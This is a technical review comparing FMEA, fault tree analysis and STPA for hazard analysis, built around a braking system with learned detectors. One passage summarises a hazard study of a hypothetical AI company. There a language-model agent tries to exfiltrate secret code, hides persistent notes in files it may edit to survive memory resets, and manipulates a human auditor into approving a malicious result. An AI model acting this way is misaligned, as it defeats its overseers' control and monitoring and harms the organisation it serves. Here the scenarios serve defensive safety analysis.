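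The defenders' case is weakest for hazards in which nothing fails. One example is a sneak circuit, an unintended path for current in a circuit with no broken parts. In one aircraft design, such a path meant that the emergency switch for the cargo doors could lower the landing gear. AutoSteve can also search for sneak circuits. An engineer states when each function should be active, and the program tries every combination of switch positions and reports any function that is active when it should not be, or inactive when it should be. This analysis uses the same component models as FMEA but no failure modes.

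The braking team could do the same by stating that the car must brake for any solid object in its lane, then simulating the intact system. The simulation would reveal the failure to brake for the overturned lorry if the simulated objects included a lorry on its side. AutoSteve can try every switch position because a circuit has a limited number of them, but nobody can list every object a car might meet on a road.

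## How fault trees and system-theoretic process analysis look for the same hazards

Fault tree analysis and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) both start from an outcome the team wants to prevent and work down to its causes. In a fault tree the causes are normally failures, whereas STPA analysts look for commands that are wrong for the situation, whether or not anything has failed.

### A fault tree for the braking system

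*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for the US nuclear regulator, explains how to build a fault tree, and NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) is an updated version. Analysts choose one unwanted event, called the top event, and identify what could directly cause it. They join these causes with an OR gate if any one is enough and with an AND gate if all must occur. They then repeat the process for each cause until they reach basic events, which they don't need to break down further.

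This fault tree for the braking system follows the same logic as the HiP-HOPS annotations and adds a power supply that both sensors share. A "miss" again lasts at least five frames.

| Event | Gate | Direct causes |
|---|---|---|
| Car does not brake for an obstacle | OR | Actuator fault; no brake command |
| No brake command | OR | Planner fault; obstacle not on the list |
| Obstacle not on the list | OR | Tracker fault; no report from either detector |
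| No report from either detector | AND | No camera report; no radar report |
| No camera report | OR | Camera detector misses the obstacle; loss of sensor power |
| No radar report | OR | Radar detector misses the obstacle; loss of sensor power |

The analysts then look for the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. If C and R are the two misses and E is the loss of power, the lower half of the tree simplifies to

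(C OR E) AND (R OR E) = E OR (C AND R).

The tree therefore has five minimal cut sets. Four contain one event each: an actuator fault, a planner fault, a tracker fault or a loss of sensor power. The fifth is the pair of misses. A camera miss and a loss of power would also stop the car from braking, but this combination is not minimal because the loss of power is enough by itself.

The fault tree adds the fifth cut set to what an ordinary FMEA finds. Teikari gives the example of two pumps that can each supply enough water alone and can each fail in four ways. An FMEA would have eight rows, and in every row the other pump would still supply the water. The fault tree has 16 minimal cut sets, one for each pair of failures that stops the flow.

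A fault tree can also give a probability for the top event. If the basic events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of its events' probabilities, and when these are all small, adding up the probabilities of the cut sets gives a good estimate for the top event. Suppose each of the four single events occurs for one obstacle in a million, and each detector misses one obstacle in a thousand. If the misses are independent, the probability that both detectors miss an obstacle is also one in a million, and the car fails to brake for five obstacles in a million. If the detectors' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the tree is unchanged, but the car fails to brake for about 305 obstacles in a million, almost all because both detectors miss.

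NASA calls fault tree analysis, like FMEA, a failure-based approach. *An introduction to fault tree analysis* describes minimal cut sets as combinations of component failures. Each event in an ordinary tree either happens or doesn't, and the tree contains only the faults that the analyst considers realistic. The late stop fits badly into such a tree. The car does brake, so the team would need another top event, "car stops too late", whose causes would be four delays that are all within their limits.

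Including only failures in a fault tree is more a habit than a rule of the method. Teikari's list of fault tree symbols includes one for external events, which are not failures. Vesely and colleagues mention a Civil War general whose three successive messages all arrived, but in the wrong order. No messenger failed, yet the mix-up could go into a tree. An analyst who asks why an obstacle is not on the list could write "the obstacle is stationary and of a kind that the camera detector does not report". The case of the overturned lorry would then be a cut set with no failure in it. But the analyst would have to think to ask what the detectors leave out when they are working.

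### Losses, controllers and unsafe commands

STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP, in which safety depends on keeping a system's behaviour within certain constraints. A system can violate a constraint because a component fails or because a working component acts on wrong information. Leveson and Thomas divide the analysis into four steps.

The team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the braking system, the losses could be injury to people and damage to vehicles. One hazard is that the car does not keep a safe distance from what is in its path. Another is that it slows so suddenly that the vehicle behind cannot stop. "Brake failure" is a component-level cause, not a hazard, and naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook others. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. The team then restates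 each hazard as a constraint, such as "the car must keep a safe distance from what is in its path".

In the second step, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses commands using a process model, its internal picture of the situation.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback | Process model |
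|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Steers, accelerates, brakes, switches the system off | View of the road, warning lights | What is ahead, and whether the system will brake for it |
| Braking planner | Sends or withdraws the brake command | Object list, speed of the car | Which objects are in the car's path, and how far away |

The detectors and the tracker are part of the planner's feedback. Just drawing the diagram can expose problems. Here the driver and the planner both control the brakes, so the designers must decide what happens if the driver presses the accelerator while the planner is braking. A conflict of this kind was one reason Uber's test car in Tempe was running without Volvo's emergency braking.

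In the third step, the team goes through every command and asks when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for too long or too briefly.

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The planner sends no brake command when a solid object is in the car's path and within stopping distance |
| Given | The planner commands hard braking when the path is clear and another vehicle is close behind |
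| Mistimed | The planner sends the brake command after the last point at which the car could stop |
| Wrong duration | The planner withdraws the brake command while the car is still moving towards an object |

Each entry must state the actual conditions that make the command unsafe, not the controller's estimate of them. STPA is also a worst-case method, so the team keeps the first entry even though an attentive driver might brake. For the same reason, the team must include a scenario that begins with a camera miss even if the radar detector works. An FMEA team might have ended its analysis of the camera miss after writing "covered by the radar detector".

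### A loss scenario in which nothing fails

The last step is to explain how each unsafe control action could happen. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons: the controller fails, its decision rules are inadequate, another controller gives it an unsafe command, or its process model is wrong. A process model can be wrong because feedback is incorrect, late, missing or misinterpreted.

In the last entry in the table, the planner withdraws the brake command too soon. Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the road, both detectors have reported the person, and the planner has begun to brake hard. The team works backwards from the unsafe action.

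| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why does the planner withdraw the command? | It brakes only for listed objects, and the pedestrian is no longer on the list |
| Why is the pedestrian no longer on the list? | The tracker has had no matching report for five frames |
| Why do the detectors send no report? | The pedestrian is outside the view of both sensors |
| Why can't the sensors see the pedestrian? | The car's nose has dipped |
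| Why has the nose dipped? | The planner commanded hard braking |

At 20 frames per second, the planner releases the brakes a quarter of a second after the sensors stop detecting the pedestrian. The camera detector still works as specified, because its function covers only pedestrians in the camera's field of view. The tracker drops objects when it should, the planner brakes for every object on its list, and the actuator carries out both the brake and release commands. The planner's process model is wrong because the designers assumed that an unreported object is absent.

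The team can turn this into a requirement that the planner must not release the brakes just because the sensors no longer detect an object in the car's path. The tracker could meet this requirement by keeping such objects on the list during hard braking and estimating where they are, though this would cause some needless braking.

Leveson and Thomas derive a similar scenario for an aircraft's automatic brakes. While the anti-skid function is operating, the measured wheel speed can momentarily drop to zero. The brake controller then wrongly registers the aircraft as stopped and does not brake. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) recommends STPA for AI systems partly because an unsafe control action can occur even when every component in the control loop works properly.

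The other disputed hazards also fit in the table. The late stop is a mistimed command, and in the case of the overturned lorry, the command is not given because the object list is empty. A pedestrian whom both detectors miss leads to the same unsafe action as the lorry, through a different scenario. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to consider safe commands that have no effect. For example, the planner might command braking in time on an icy road, but the tyres slide.

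### What learned components have required

Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, reviewed 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with learned components, most often autonomous vehicles, and found two gaps. Only two of the papers analysed the development process as well as the system in operation, although a detector's error may come from its data or training. And every paper took a whole component as its smallest unit of analysis, so none analysed the parts of a neural network separately.

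Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, with the developers as controllers. It also divides the network into layers. They tried it on an emergency braking system that learns by trial and error when to brake. One unsafe action was a developer leaving a goal out of the reward function, the formula that scores the system's behaviour during training. The system may then learn to brake badly. Another was a layer extracting too little information from its input because of its settings.

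Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as comprehensive at identifying hazards and their causes, and ordinary STPA as only partly so, but they rate DeepSTPA as slower and harder to use. These are the researchers' own ratings, without hazard counts, and DeepSTPA's larger diagram was bound to produce more entries. Some of the entries are also vague by the standards of STPA. For example, "Wrong hyperparameter setting" (a hyperparameter is a setting the developer chooses before training) reads more like a failure mode because it does not state when a setting is unsafe.

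Extending the diagram to the data is still a good idea. If the braking team adds its data collection, it will see that one process supplies the training data for both detectors. It can then write an unsafe control action that it would not find from a diagram of the car alone: "the team approves recordings with few people pushing carts, when both detectors will learn from them".

Senczyszyn and colleagues changed STPA differently, for systems trained by trial and error. A single trained network controls their simulated delivery drone, so the control structure has no separate parts for navigation and obstacle avoidance. They instead divided the mission into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They then listed unsafe actions for the obstacle avoidance phase and flew the drone past trees in increasing wind.

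| Wind speed | Successful flights past one tree |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 metres per second | 100% |
| 4.5 metres per second | 95% |
| 9 metres per second | 55% |
| 18 metres per second | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90 percent. Even in the successful flights past one tree in still air, the drone came closer than the required 25 centimetres. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. That conclusion is generous, since the drone failed in 5 percent of flights at that speed. The tests in still air consisted of only 20 flights, and 20 successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 14 percent. The researchers planned more training in wind but did not report its results. They used STPA to decide what to look for, but found the loss scenarios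 by examining simulated flights, not by reasoning from a control structure.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) treats the model as a single component and analyses the organisation around it. In the paper's scenario, an AI company lets a language-model agent run experiments with secret code, without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy. Other models check the agent's work, and a human auditor inspects suspicious results. The loss to prevent is the theft of the code.

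Mylius chose four unsafe control actions and worked out a loss scenario for each. In the first, the safety team detects an attempt to send code out of the company but delays the shutdown because of commercial pressure. In the second, the agent makes small changes to files it is allowed to edit and uses them as notes that survive its memory resets. In the third, the agent persuades an auditor to approve a malicious result. In the fourth, an ordinary software bug leaves the agent's memory intact after a reset, a failure that an FMEA could have listed.

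These scenarios include causes that were not explicit in an existing outline of a safety argument for the same set-up, which was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found them. The set-up was also hypothetical, so the study shows that the method produces plausible scenarios for such a company, but not that any company has these problems.

### Objections to STPA

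The results depend on who does the analysis and how they draw the diagram. Mylius listed 14 entities and 18 hazards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), a second study of AI agents inside a company, used three controllers and eight hazards. The difference is partly deliberate, because Carlucci and colleagues chose a more abstract model and a wider range of losses. But they also say that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly arrive at different structures and hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which make an analyst's judgements open to inspection without removing them.

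Leveson and Thomas reply that mistakes in the diagram usually matter little. A team that labels a command as feedback, for example, will not examine it as a possible unsafe control action, but will find the same problem when it looks for missing or delayed feedback. This works only for items that the diagram includes but mislabels. If the braking team leaves out data collection, no later step will add it. FMEA has the same weakness, since its results also depend on what the team lists. Teikari rates STPA as offering more guidance than FMEA but requiring more expertise in the method.

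STPA does not rank its findings by probability either. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking them by the losses they lead to, since the team can trace every finding to a loss. This hardly helps with the braking system, because most of the scenarios can end in a pedestrian's death. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their findings, arguing that estimates made without operational data would give a false impression of precision.

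Leveson and Thomas argue that failure probabilities make sense only for random events, and that software and people do not fail at random. This is a good argument against assigning a failure rate to the planner's code. It is weaker for a learned detector, because a team can measure the detector's miss rate for a given mix of pedestrians and weather. A braking team that ignored this rate would lose information useful to its decisions.

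The number of scenarios grows quickly. If a system has six commands and the team considers four types of unsafe action in five situations each, it has 120 entries. At five scenarios per entry and ten minutes per scenario, the work takes two and a half weeks. The total grows in proportion to the number of commands, so it grows much more slowly than the number of combinations in an FMEA. But the method doesn't limit the team to five situations. Mylius recommends starting with the most serious losses, and cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

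Language models can now draft much of this material. Carlucci and colleagues had one model suggest loss scenarios and another group them. They treat the results as candidates to check and warn that this approach can skew which scenarios people consider.

STPA has little to analyse inside a single large model. If the braking team replaced its detectors, tracker and planner with one network that turns images into brake pressure, the four unsafe control actions would stay the same. But the chain of questions would end at "the network did not respond to the pedestrian", and the table that led to the dipping nose would shrink to one row. DeepSTPA analyses the network's layers, but Leveson and Thomas describe control as making purposeful decisions to achieve goals, and a layer that multiplies numbers makes no such decisions. Dividing the task into phases, as Senczyszyn and colleagues do, seems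 more promising, although they concede that it relies on expert judgement and cannot guarantee that the tests find every loss scenario. Mylius studies the people and safeguards around the model instead, which reveals little about why the model errs.

The main objection to STPA for the two detectors is that it can identify a shared error but cannot measure how often it occurs. The scenario "both detectors miss the same pedestrian" is worded the same whether it happens once or 300 times in a million obstacles. STPA's defenders can fairly say that an ordinary FMEA doesn't measure this either, and that the worst-case rule at least keeps the scenario on the list. The team needs the joint tests to decide whether two detectors are enough.

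### Finding failures or prompting people to imagine them

In the worked example, STPA's questions led the team to ask why feedback might disappear after a correct command, which no row of the FMEA worksheet would have required. The team could answer because they knew that a car dips under braking. The control structure diagram did not show this tilt, and Leveson and Thomas note that such diagrams do not usually show purely physical relationships. An analyst who had never noticed the dip could have followed every step and stopped at the third question. The example therefore suggests a more modest claim than Leveson and Thomas's statement that STPA can identify "unknown unknowns" early in development.

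The handbook's aircraft example has a similar limitation. The handbook lists wheels skimming over a wet runway among the reasons a brake controller might not register a landing, and it also describes an accident in which this happened. The example shows that the method can accommodate the accident, but it can't show that analysts who had never heard of the accident would have thought of wet runways.

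The claim that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete applies only to the types themselves. Any unsafe brake command must be missing, unwanted, mistimed or of the wrong duration, so the types cover every case. Analysts still have to identify the circumstances that make a control action unsafe and the reasons why a controller might act that way.

STPA therefore gives people better prompts for imagining emergent failures, but it does not detect the failures itself. In the cause column of an FMEA, engineers ask what could have made an item fail. In STPA they also ask how a controller could do the wrong thing while every item works, so they can think of the lorry, the late stop and the dipping nose without first imagining a defect. STPA helps least when the team doesn't know what a network has learned. The team can write "both detectors miss the same pedestrian" on its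 first day, but it needs test recordings, or someone who has seen it happen, to learn that the pedestrian is pushing a cart.

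## What studies comparing the methods have found

If STPA prompts analysts to think of hazards that FMEA leaves out, applying both methods to the same system should produce different lists. In published comparisons, analysts usually list somewhat more hazards with STPA. But the studies are small, and nearly all of them count the hazards listed without checking them against a list of the system's real hazards.

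### Two analysts and one collision avoidance system

Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA and FMEA on a forward collision avoidance system much like the braking example. One researcher had carried out an STPA of the system for an earlier study. A second, with 20 years' experience in industry, carried out an FMEA from the same documents without looking at the STPA results. Both analyses took about the same time. The first researcher matched the two sets of results, and the second checked the matches.

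The FMEA had 21 hazards, counting each failure mode as one, and the STPA had 22. According to a diagram in the paper, analysts found 13 hazards with both methods, 9 only with STPA and 8 only with FMEA. However, the paper's list of matches pairs 11 STPA hazards with 13 FMEA rows, because two of the STPA hazards cover two rows each. One of these, a wrong or missing calculation of the vehicle's status and the probability of a collision, matches one FMEA row for a wrong probability and another for a wrong estimate of an object's speed. The list therefore leaves 11 STPA hazards without a match, compared with 9 in the diagram.

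Some of the unmatched hazards also look alike.

| Listed as found only with STPA | Listed as found only with FMEA |
|---|---|
| The object detection system sends incorrect input | The radar and camera give wrong results |
| The brake signal with the required pressure is missing | The brake controller fails to operate the brakes |
| The signal to switch off the engine is missing, so torque stays high | A software defect in the ignition control keeps the car from stopping properly |

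The totals change if a reader treats these as three more matches.

| Way of counting | Both methods | STPA only | FMEA only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's diagram | 13 | 9 | 8 | 30 |
| The paper's matches, counted as STPA hazards | 11 | 11 | 8 | 30 |
| The paper's matches, counted as FMEA rows | 13 | 11 | 8 | 32 |
| Three more matches, counted as STPA hazards | 14 | 8 | 5 | 27 |

Counts like these depend on how finely each analyst divides the hazards. In the braking example, splitting "misses a pedestrian" into short and long misses added a row to the worksheet, although the car had not changed.

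Sulaman and colleagues also sorted the hazards by type, allowing more than one type per hazard. They classed 27 percent of the shared hazards as component interaction errors, along with 18 percent of those found only with STPA and none of those found only with FMEA. Based on the list of matches, these shares are 3 of 11, 2 of 11 and 0 of 8, so the STPA analyst found five interaction hazards and the FMEA analyst found three of the same five. This gives critics of FMEA some support, but the difference is only two hazards, and the result counts against the claim that FMEA cannot find interaction hazards at all.

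The larger difference was that the STPA listed more causes for each hazard, including late messages and gaps in a controller's picture of the situation. Sulaman and colleagues attribute this to STPA's keywords, such as "not provided" and "provided too late". Only the FMEA included a rating of each risk.

Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other, because each found hazards that the other missed. But only one person used each method, and two people using the same method would also produce different lists. Suppose the system has 35 hazards, and two analysts using the same method each have a 61 percent chance of finding each one. On average, each analyst would find about 21 hazards, 13 of them in common and 8 that the other missed, which almost exactly matches the paper's diagram. Differences between the two analysts could therefore explain the whole result. This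 doesn't prove that the methods are interchangeable, because one could fit almost any overlap by choosing a suitable number of hazards. Sulaman and colleagues accept that two analysts starting from the same information will very probably reach different results, but they consider the problem negligible in their own study because both analysts were experienced.

The study is also a weak test of the disputed hazards. One FMEA row covers the radar and camera together, but the cause it lists is a software defect or a failed device. The STPA treats late and missing detection signals as the same hazard. Neither list includes the case where both sensors work normally but miss an object.

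### An experiment with 21 students

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis once, each on a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning system. The groups rotated so that a strong group or an easy system could not favour one method overall. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours to use it to derive safety requirements for the software.

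| | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of all reported requirements | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Average share of requirement types covered | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Average time | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report that STPA was significantly more effective than FMEA (p = 0.021) but significantly slower (p = 0.006). Students in the study rated STPA as more applicable to software, but did not find either method significantly easier to use or understand.

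The statistical comparison of effectiveness uses only nine reports, three for each method, rather than 21 independent results, because each group submitted one joint report per method.

The first row of the table is also hard to interpret. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call this measure recall, which normally means the share of the correct answers that someone finds. They calculate it by dividing the number of requirements reported with one method by the number reported with all three combined. The three averages add up to exactly 100 percent. They would add up to more if groups using different methods had found some of the same requirements and the total had counted each only once. Either the methods never led to the same requirement, which is hard to believe for something as simple as a train door, or the total includes duplicates. In both cases the measure reflects how many requirements the groups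 reported, not how many of them were correct or important.

STPA's lead is smaller after adjusting for time. Its share of the requirements was 36 percent larger than FMEA's, but the groups spent 23 percent longer on it, so they produced about 10 percent more per minute. However, the STPA groups might have found more with extra time, since on average they used 116 of their 120 minutes, while the FMEA groups stopped with 26 minutes left.

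The second row measures variety and depends less on how much a group wrote. STPA led FMEA by only seven percentage points, even though the researchers took some of the categories from a classification of control flaws in a book by Leveson, who developed STPA. They had also predicted that STPA would do best. These points do not invalidate the experiment, which has the best design of the studies described here. Its results are good evidence that beginners write more requirements with STPA when they have time for it, but weaker evidence that it helps them find hazards they would miss with FMEA.

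### Nuclear plants, aircraft and spacecraft

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, compared methods on the digital controls of nuclear power plants. It considered six approaches and found that none was sufficient alone, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Certification of the Minutes of the Meeting of the ACRS Subcommittee* (2015).

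At a hearing in September 2013, EPRI's analysts told an NRC committee that they had first tried each method in isolation. One example, based partly on a real plant shutdown, was a cooling water system with two controllers, the second of which takes over if the first fails. In the FMEA, the analysts recorded that a failure of the first controller has no effect because the backup takes over, and went no further. They used the fault tree to list the pairs of failures that would disable both controllers. Bruce Geddes, one of the analysts, said that an FMEA of this system could run to thousands of pages without identifying those pairs.

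John Stetkar, a committee member, objected that the analysts could have asked what happens if the backup fails too. He attributed the limitation to "the person implementing the FMEA process, not the FMEA itself". Geddes replied that analysts can go beyond single failures, but the worksheets are laid out for single failures and switching to a fault tree is probably easier. Both points are consistent with the FMEA standards. The row for the first controller has the same flaw as the entry "covered by the radar detector" in the braking team's worksheet.

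EPRI's work also included an unusually good test of STPA, because it compared the methods on a real accident instead of by counting hazards. Teikari reports that the accident had happened on the plant design EPRI used, and that the analysts, who did not know about it, found a scenario for it only when they used STPA. But this was one accident on one design, and Teikari's source is an introduction to STPA by Leveson and others, not EPRI's own report.

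Teikari describes two other comparisons in which the STPA came after a conventional analysis.

| System | Earlier analysis | Result of the STPA |
|---|---|---|
| A shutdown system at the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada | FMEA | More hazards, failure modes and causes, but none of particular significance |
| A Japanese cargo spacecraft for the International Space Station | Fault tree analysis | All the causes in the fault trees, plus others such as delayed commands and feedback |

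STPA came second in both cases, which favours it because the second analyst can learn from the first analysis. The Darlington result is more relevant here because it involves FMEA. The additional findings there mattered little, so counting findings is not enough to compare the methods.

In 2014 Leveson and four others compared STPA with ARP 4761, a recommended process for assessing the safety of aircraft, using a wheel brake system as the example. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's summary, STPA identified hazards that ARP 4761 omitted, especially hazards involving software, human factors and operations. The study also compared the two approaches' goals, their assumptions about accidents, and the roles they give to people and software. FMEA is only one of several techniques in ARP 4761, alongside fault trees and common cause analysis, so the comparison does not isolate its effect. A weakness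 in the whole process could come from any of these techniques or from how they are combined.

*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* likewise prefers STPA, but to functional hazard analysis, not to FMEA.

Leveson also took part in the spacecraft comparison. A method's inventor is likely to apply it with more skill and enthusiasm than the alternative, even when trying to be fair. Teikari noted in 2014 that nearly all experience with STPA had come from Leveson and her students. Sulaman and colleagues gave this as the reason for their own study, which found a smaller difference between the methods than STPA's developers had.

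### Systems with learned components

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to products that generate images from written descriptions. They analysed three stages separately.

| Stage | FMEA failure modes | STPA unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image generator with filters for text and images | 14 | 16 |
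| Use by a film-maker | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals are weak evidence about how the methods compare, because both depend on how much of the system the analysts covered. For the FMEA of the training data, they listed three to five ways that each of six filtering steps could go wrong. For the STPA, they examined four of the six control actions in their diagram, and including the other two would probably have raised the total. Rismani and colleagues present the lists as illustrations and don't claim that they are complete. The same lead author carried out all six analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each, so ideas from one could easily have carried over into another.

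Both methods led the researchers to a problem they had not seen discussed before. A filter meant to remove non-English text may also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. The product would then work less well for artists from those groups. Only the STPA included the possibility that the safety team gives the product team its filtering requirements too late. At the second stage, the STPA also showed that the product team never receives results from the filter that checks finished images as feedback.

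The analysts found these organisational problems because their STPA diagram included the teams, whereas the FMEA of the training data covered only the filtering steps. If the FMEA had included the step "send the filtering requirements", "sent too late" would have been an obvious failure mode. FMEA can therefore cover such a problem, but STPA makes it harder to overlook because the analyst must draw who controls what before looking for anything unsafe.

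Sulaman and colleagues summarise a 2007 experiment in which Stålhane and Sindre compared FMEA with misuse cases, which are descriptions of how people could use a system in harmful ways. Misuse cases were better for finding failures in the interaction with users, and FMEA was better for finding failures in the system's inner workings. In both studies, analysts found more problems in the parts of the system that their method made them describe.

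In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA into PHASE, a guideline for AI systems. They tried it on a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump and an image generator, drawing three control diagrams for each. In the sepsis system, a hazard could arise without any part breaking. The system should raise an alarm before doctors suspect an infection, but the team preparing the data might include clinical variables that reveal a doctor's suspicion. The model could then do well in tests by repeating what doctors already suspected.

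The study did not include an FMEA for comparison, so it can show that STPA works for such systems but not that it works better than FMEA. The most common unsafe control actions also involved a malfunctioning controller, such as an insulin pump that cannot release the necessary dose. An FMEA of the pump would almost certainly list that failure.

Kaloudi and Li reach the clearest conclusion against FMEA. In their drone swarm comparison, they rated variants of FMEA and STPA on seven factors that contribute to emergent risk.

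| Factor | FMEA variant | STPA variant |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific unknowns | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Loss of safety margins through tight coupling | Not addressed | Thorough |
| Feedback that amplifies a disturbance | Not addressed | Thorough |
| Changes over time | Not addressed | Thorough |
| Communication | Partial | Partial |
| Information hidden in parts of the system | Not addressed | Not addressed |
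| Malicious acts | Partial | Partial |

The three factors on which STPA does better closely match the hazards that critics say FMEA misses. But Kaloudi and Li took their ratings from published descriptions of the methods, so the table summarises what researchers believe about them. Several of the ratings for the FMEA variant cite a single earlier study that Li co-authored about an autonomous boat.

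The row on hidden information matters most for learned components. Kaloudi and Li explain the low ratings by saying that neither variant can deal with software whose reasoning nobody can inspect, such as a neural network. Rismani and colleagues had the same difficulty in their 2023 study, where they did not analyse the inside of the image generator because they found it hard to divide into components or to draw as a control structure.

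### What a decisive study would need

Comparing the methods first requires a list of real hazards that the analysts have not seen. EPRI had only one such hazard. Researchers could collect more from accidents and recalls, leaving out cases as well known as the Uber crash, and give each team only the design documents from before the event. They could also design hazards into an invented system, but people with no stake in either method should choose them, because a list of broken parts would favour FMEA and a list of mistimed commands would favour STPA.

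The system should include learned components and all four kinds of disputed hazard. For the braking system, the list could include the late stop, the overturned lorry, the people pushing carts whom both detectors miss, and the dipping of the vehicle's nose under braking. Every team would need access to the same test recordings, because without them no team would identify the hazard to people pushing carts, whichever method it used.

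To separate the effect of the method from differences between teams, a study would need several teams per method, and more if the effect is small. Suppose the list has 20 hazards and FMEA teams find 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 3 between teams for either method. If STPA teams find 12 on average, a study needs about 36 teams per method to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If they find 14, it needs about ten. With three people per team working for two days, the larger study would take 432 person-days. It would take fewer if each team used both methods on different systems, as in Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's experiment, which had three groups.

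Some teams should use an ordinary FMEA and others a version with rows for interfaces and pairs of failures, because defenders of FMEA can fairly say that the ordinary worksheet is not its best version. To test whether FMEA and STPA complement each other, some teams should split their time between the two while others spend the same total time on one. Otherwise the combination could do better only because it took longer.

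The scoring should count irrelevant hazards as well as relevant ones. Sulaman and colleagues defined an effective method as one that identifies many relevant hazards and few irrelevant ones, but they had no independent list for telling the two apart. Judges would also need to see the findings in neutral language, since a phrase like "unsafe control action" reveals which method was used.

Companies could collect some of this evidence more cheaply. For example, a carmaker that keeps dated copies of its FMEA and STPA documents could check after each recall whether either document listed the hazard and whether anyone had acted on it.

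## The case for keeping FMEA as one method among several

The published comparisons are too small to show that STPA makes FMEA unnecessary, or the reverse. Engineers who want to keep FMEA rely mostly on other arguments:

1. Nobody designed FMEA to stand alone, so the critics are attacking a misuse of it.
2. It examines the causes of component errors, and the controls against them, in more detail than top-down methods do.
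3. It ranks risks and suits supplier contracts and audits.
4. Engineers already know it, so it gets done.
5. Many emergent hazards include component errors, which FMEA can help to reduce.

### A method that was never meant to stand alone

Supporters of FMEA also recommend other methods. PTC, which sells FMEA software, points users to fault trees, sneak circuit analysis and simulation for multiple failures and timing problems. *Effective FMEAs*, by the reliability consultant Carlson, treats "correctly done FMEAs" as essential to quality and reliability. Yet it also has chapters on fault trees and other techniques, according to Quality Digest (2012).

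Companies may not be following this advice. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a German car industry guide to 15 methods, says that engineers still typically analyse software risks with methods designed mainly for hardware. It singles out the latest version of FMEA as limited for this purpose. It adds that the rules of the IATF, which sets quality requirements for car suppliers, restrict the choice of method. VDA gives no figures, but if it is right, the practice that critics object to is common.

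Those who argue for keeping FMEA also accept the weaker of the critics' two conclusions, that FMEA alone is insufficient. In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, an industrial case study, Zeller (2023) writes that assessing potential failures is not enough for such systems and that engineers must also consider the insufficiencies of the algorithms.

### The ML FMEA and its Step Zero

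The fullest defence of FMEA for learned components comes from engineers at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, and TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, presented in April 2025, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues apply the method to the process that produces a model instead of to the finished model. They borrow from process FMEA, in which manufacturers ask how each step of production could go wrong. Their process has 11 steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the field, and their worksheet comes filled in with failure modes, causes and remedies.

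The ML FMEA's developers describe it as "not designed to be a stand-alone tool". At Torc's online talk *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (June 2025), one of them said that using it without a hazard and risk analysis would be "problematic" and would not satisfy a safety assessor. Another explained that the severity ratings come from the system level. The braking team, for example, cannot rate the severity of a gap in its training data until it knows that the gap could lead to a pedestrian's death.

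*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) makes hazard analysis of the whole system part of the ML FMEA method. It adds a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and does this analysis, and another step for constructing labels or reward signals. It illustrates both steps with an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot.

Step Zero concedes the critics' weaker conclusion, because it means that an FMEA of the training process needs a list of hazards from elsewhere. The engineers had already said in 2025 that a hazard analysis must come first, so this is hardly a change in their position. Step Zero does not concede that other methods should replace FMEA.

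What the team finds in Step Zero depends on the method it uses. Carmakers often use hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which VDA describes as identifying hazards that arise from malfunctions. A braking team using HARA would list "the car does not brake", but nothing in the procedure would lead it to ask what the detectors leave out when they are working, so it could miss the overturned lorry. With STPA, the team would have to ask when withholding the brake command is unsafe, even if nothing has malfunctioned.

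### How much detail FMEA adds

If the camera detector misses people in dark clothing, the obvious entry in the cause column is "too few training images". At the Torc event, one of the ML FMEA's developers warned against stopping there, because the images may be adequate and the labellers may have made systematic mistakes. The table below adapts four failure modes from Schmitt and colleagues to the braking system.

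| Step | How it could lead to the misses | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Request data | The requests are late, so all the recordings come from summer, when few people wear dark coats | Specify seasons and times of day |
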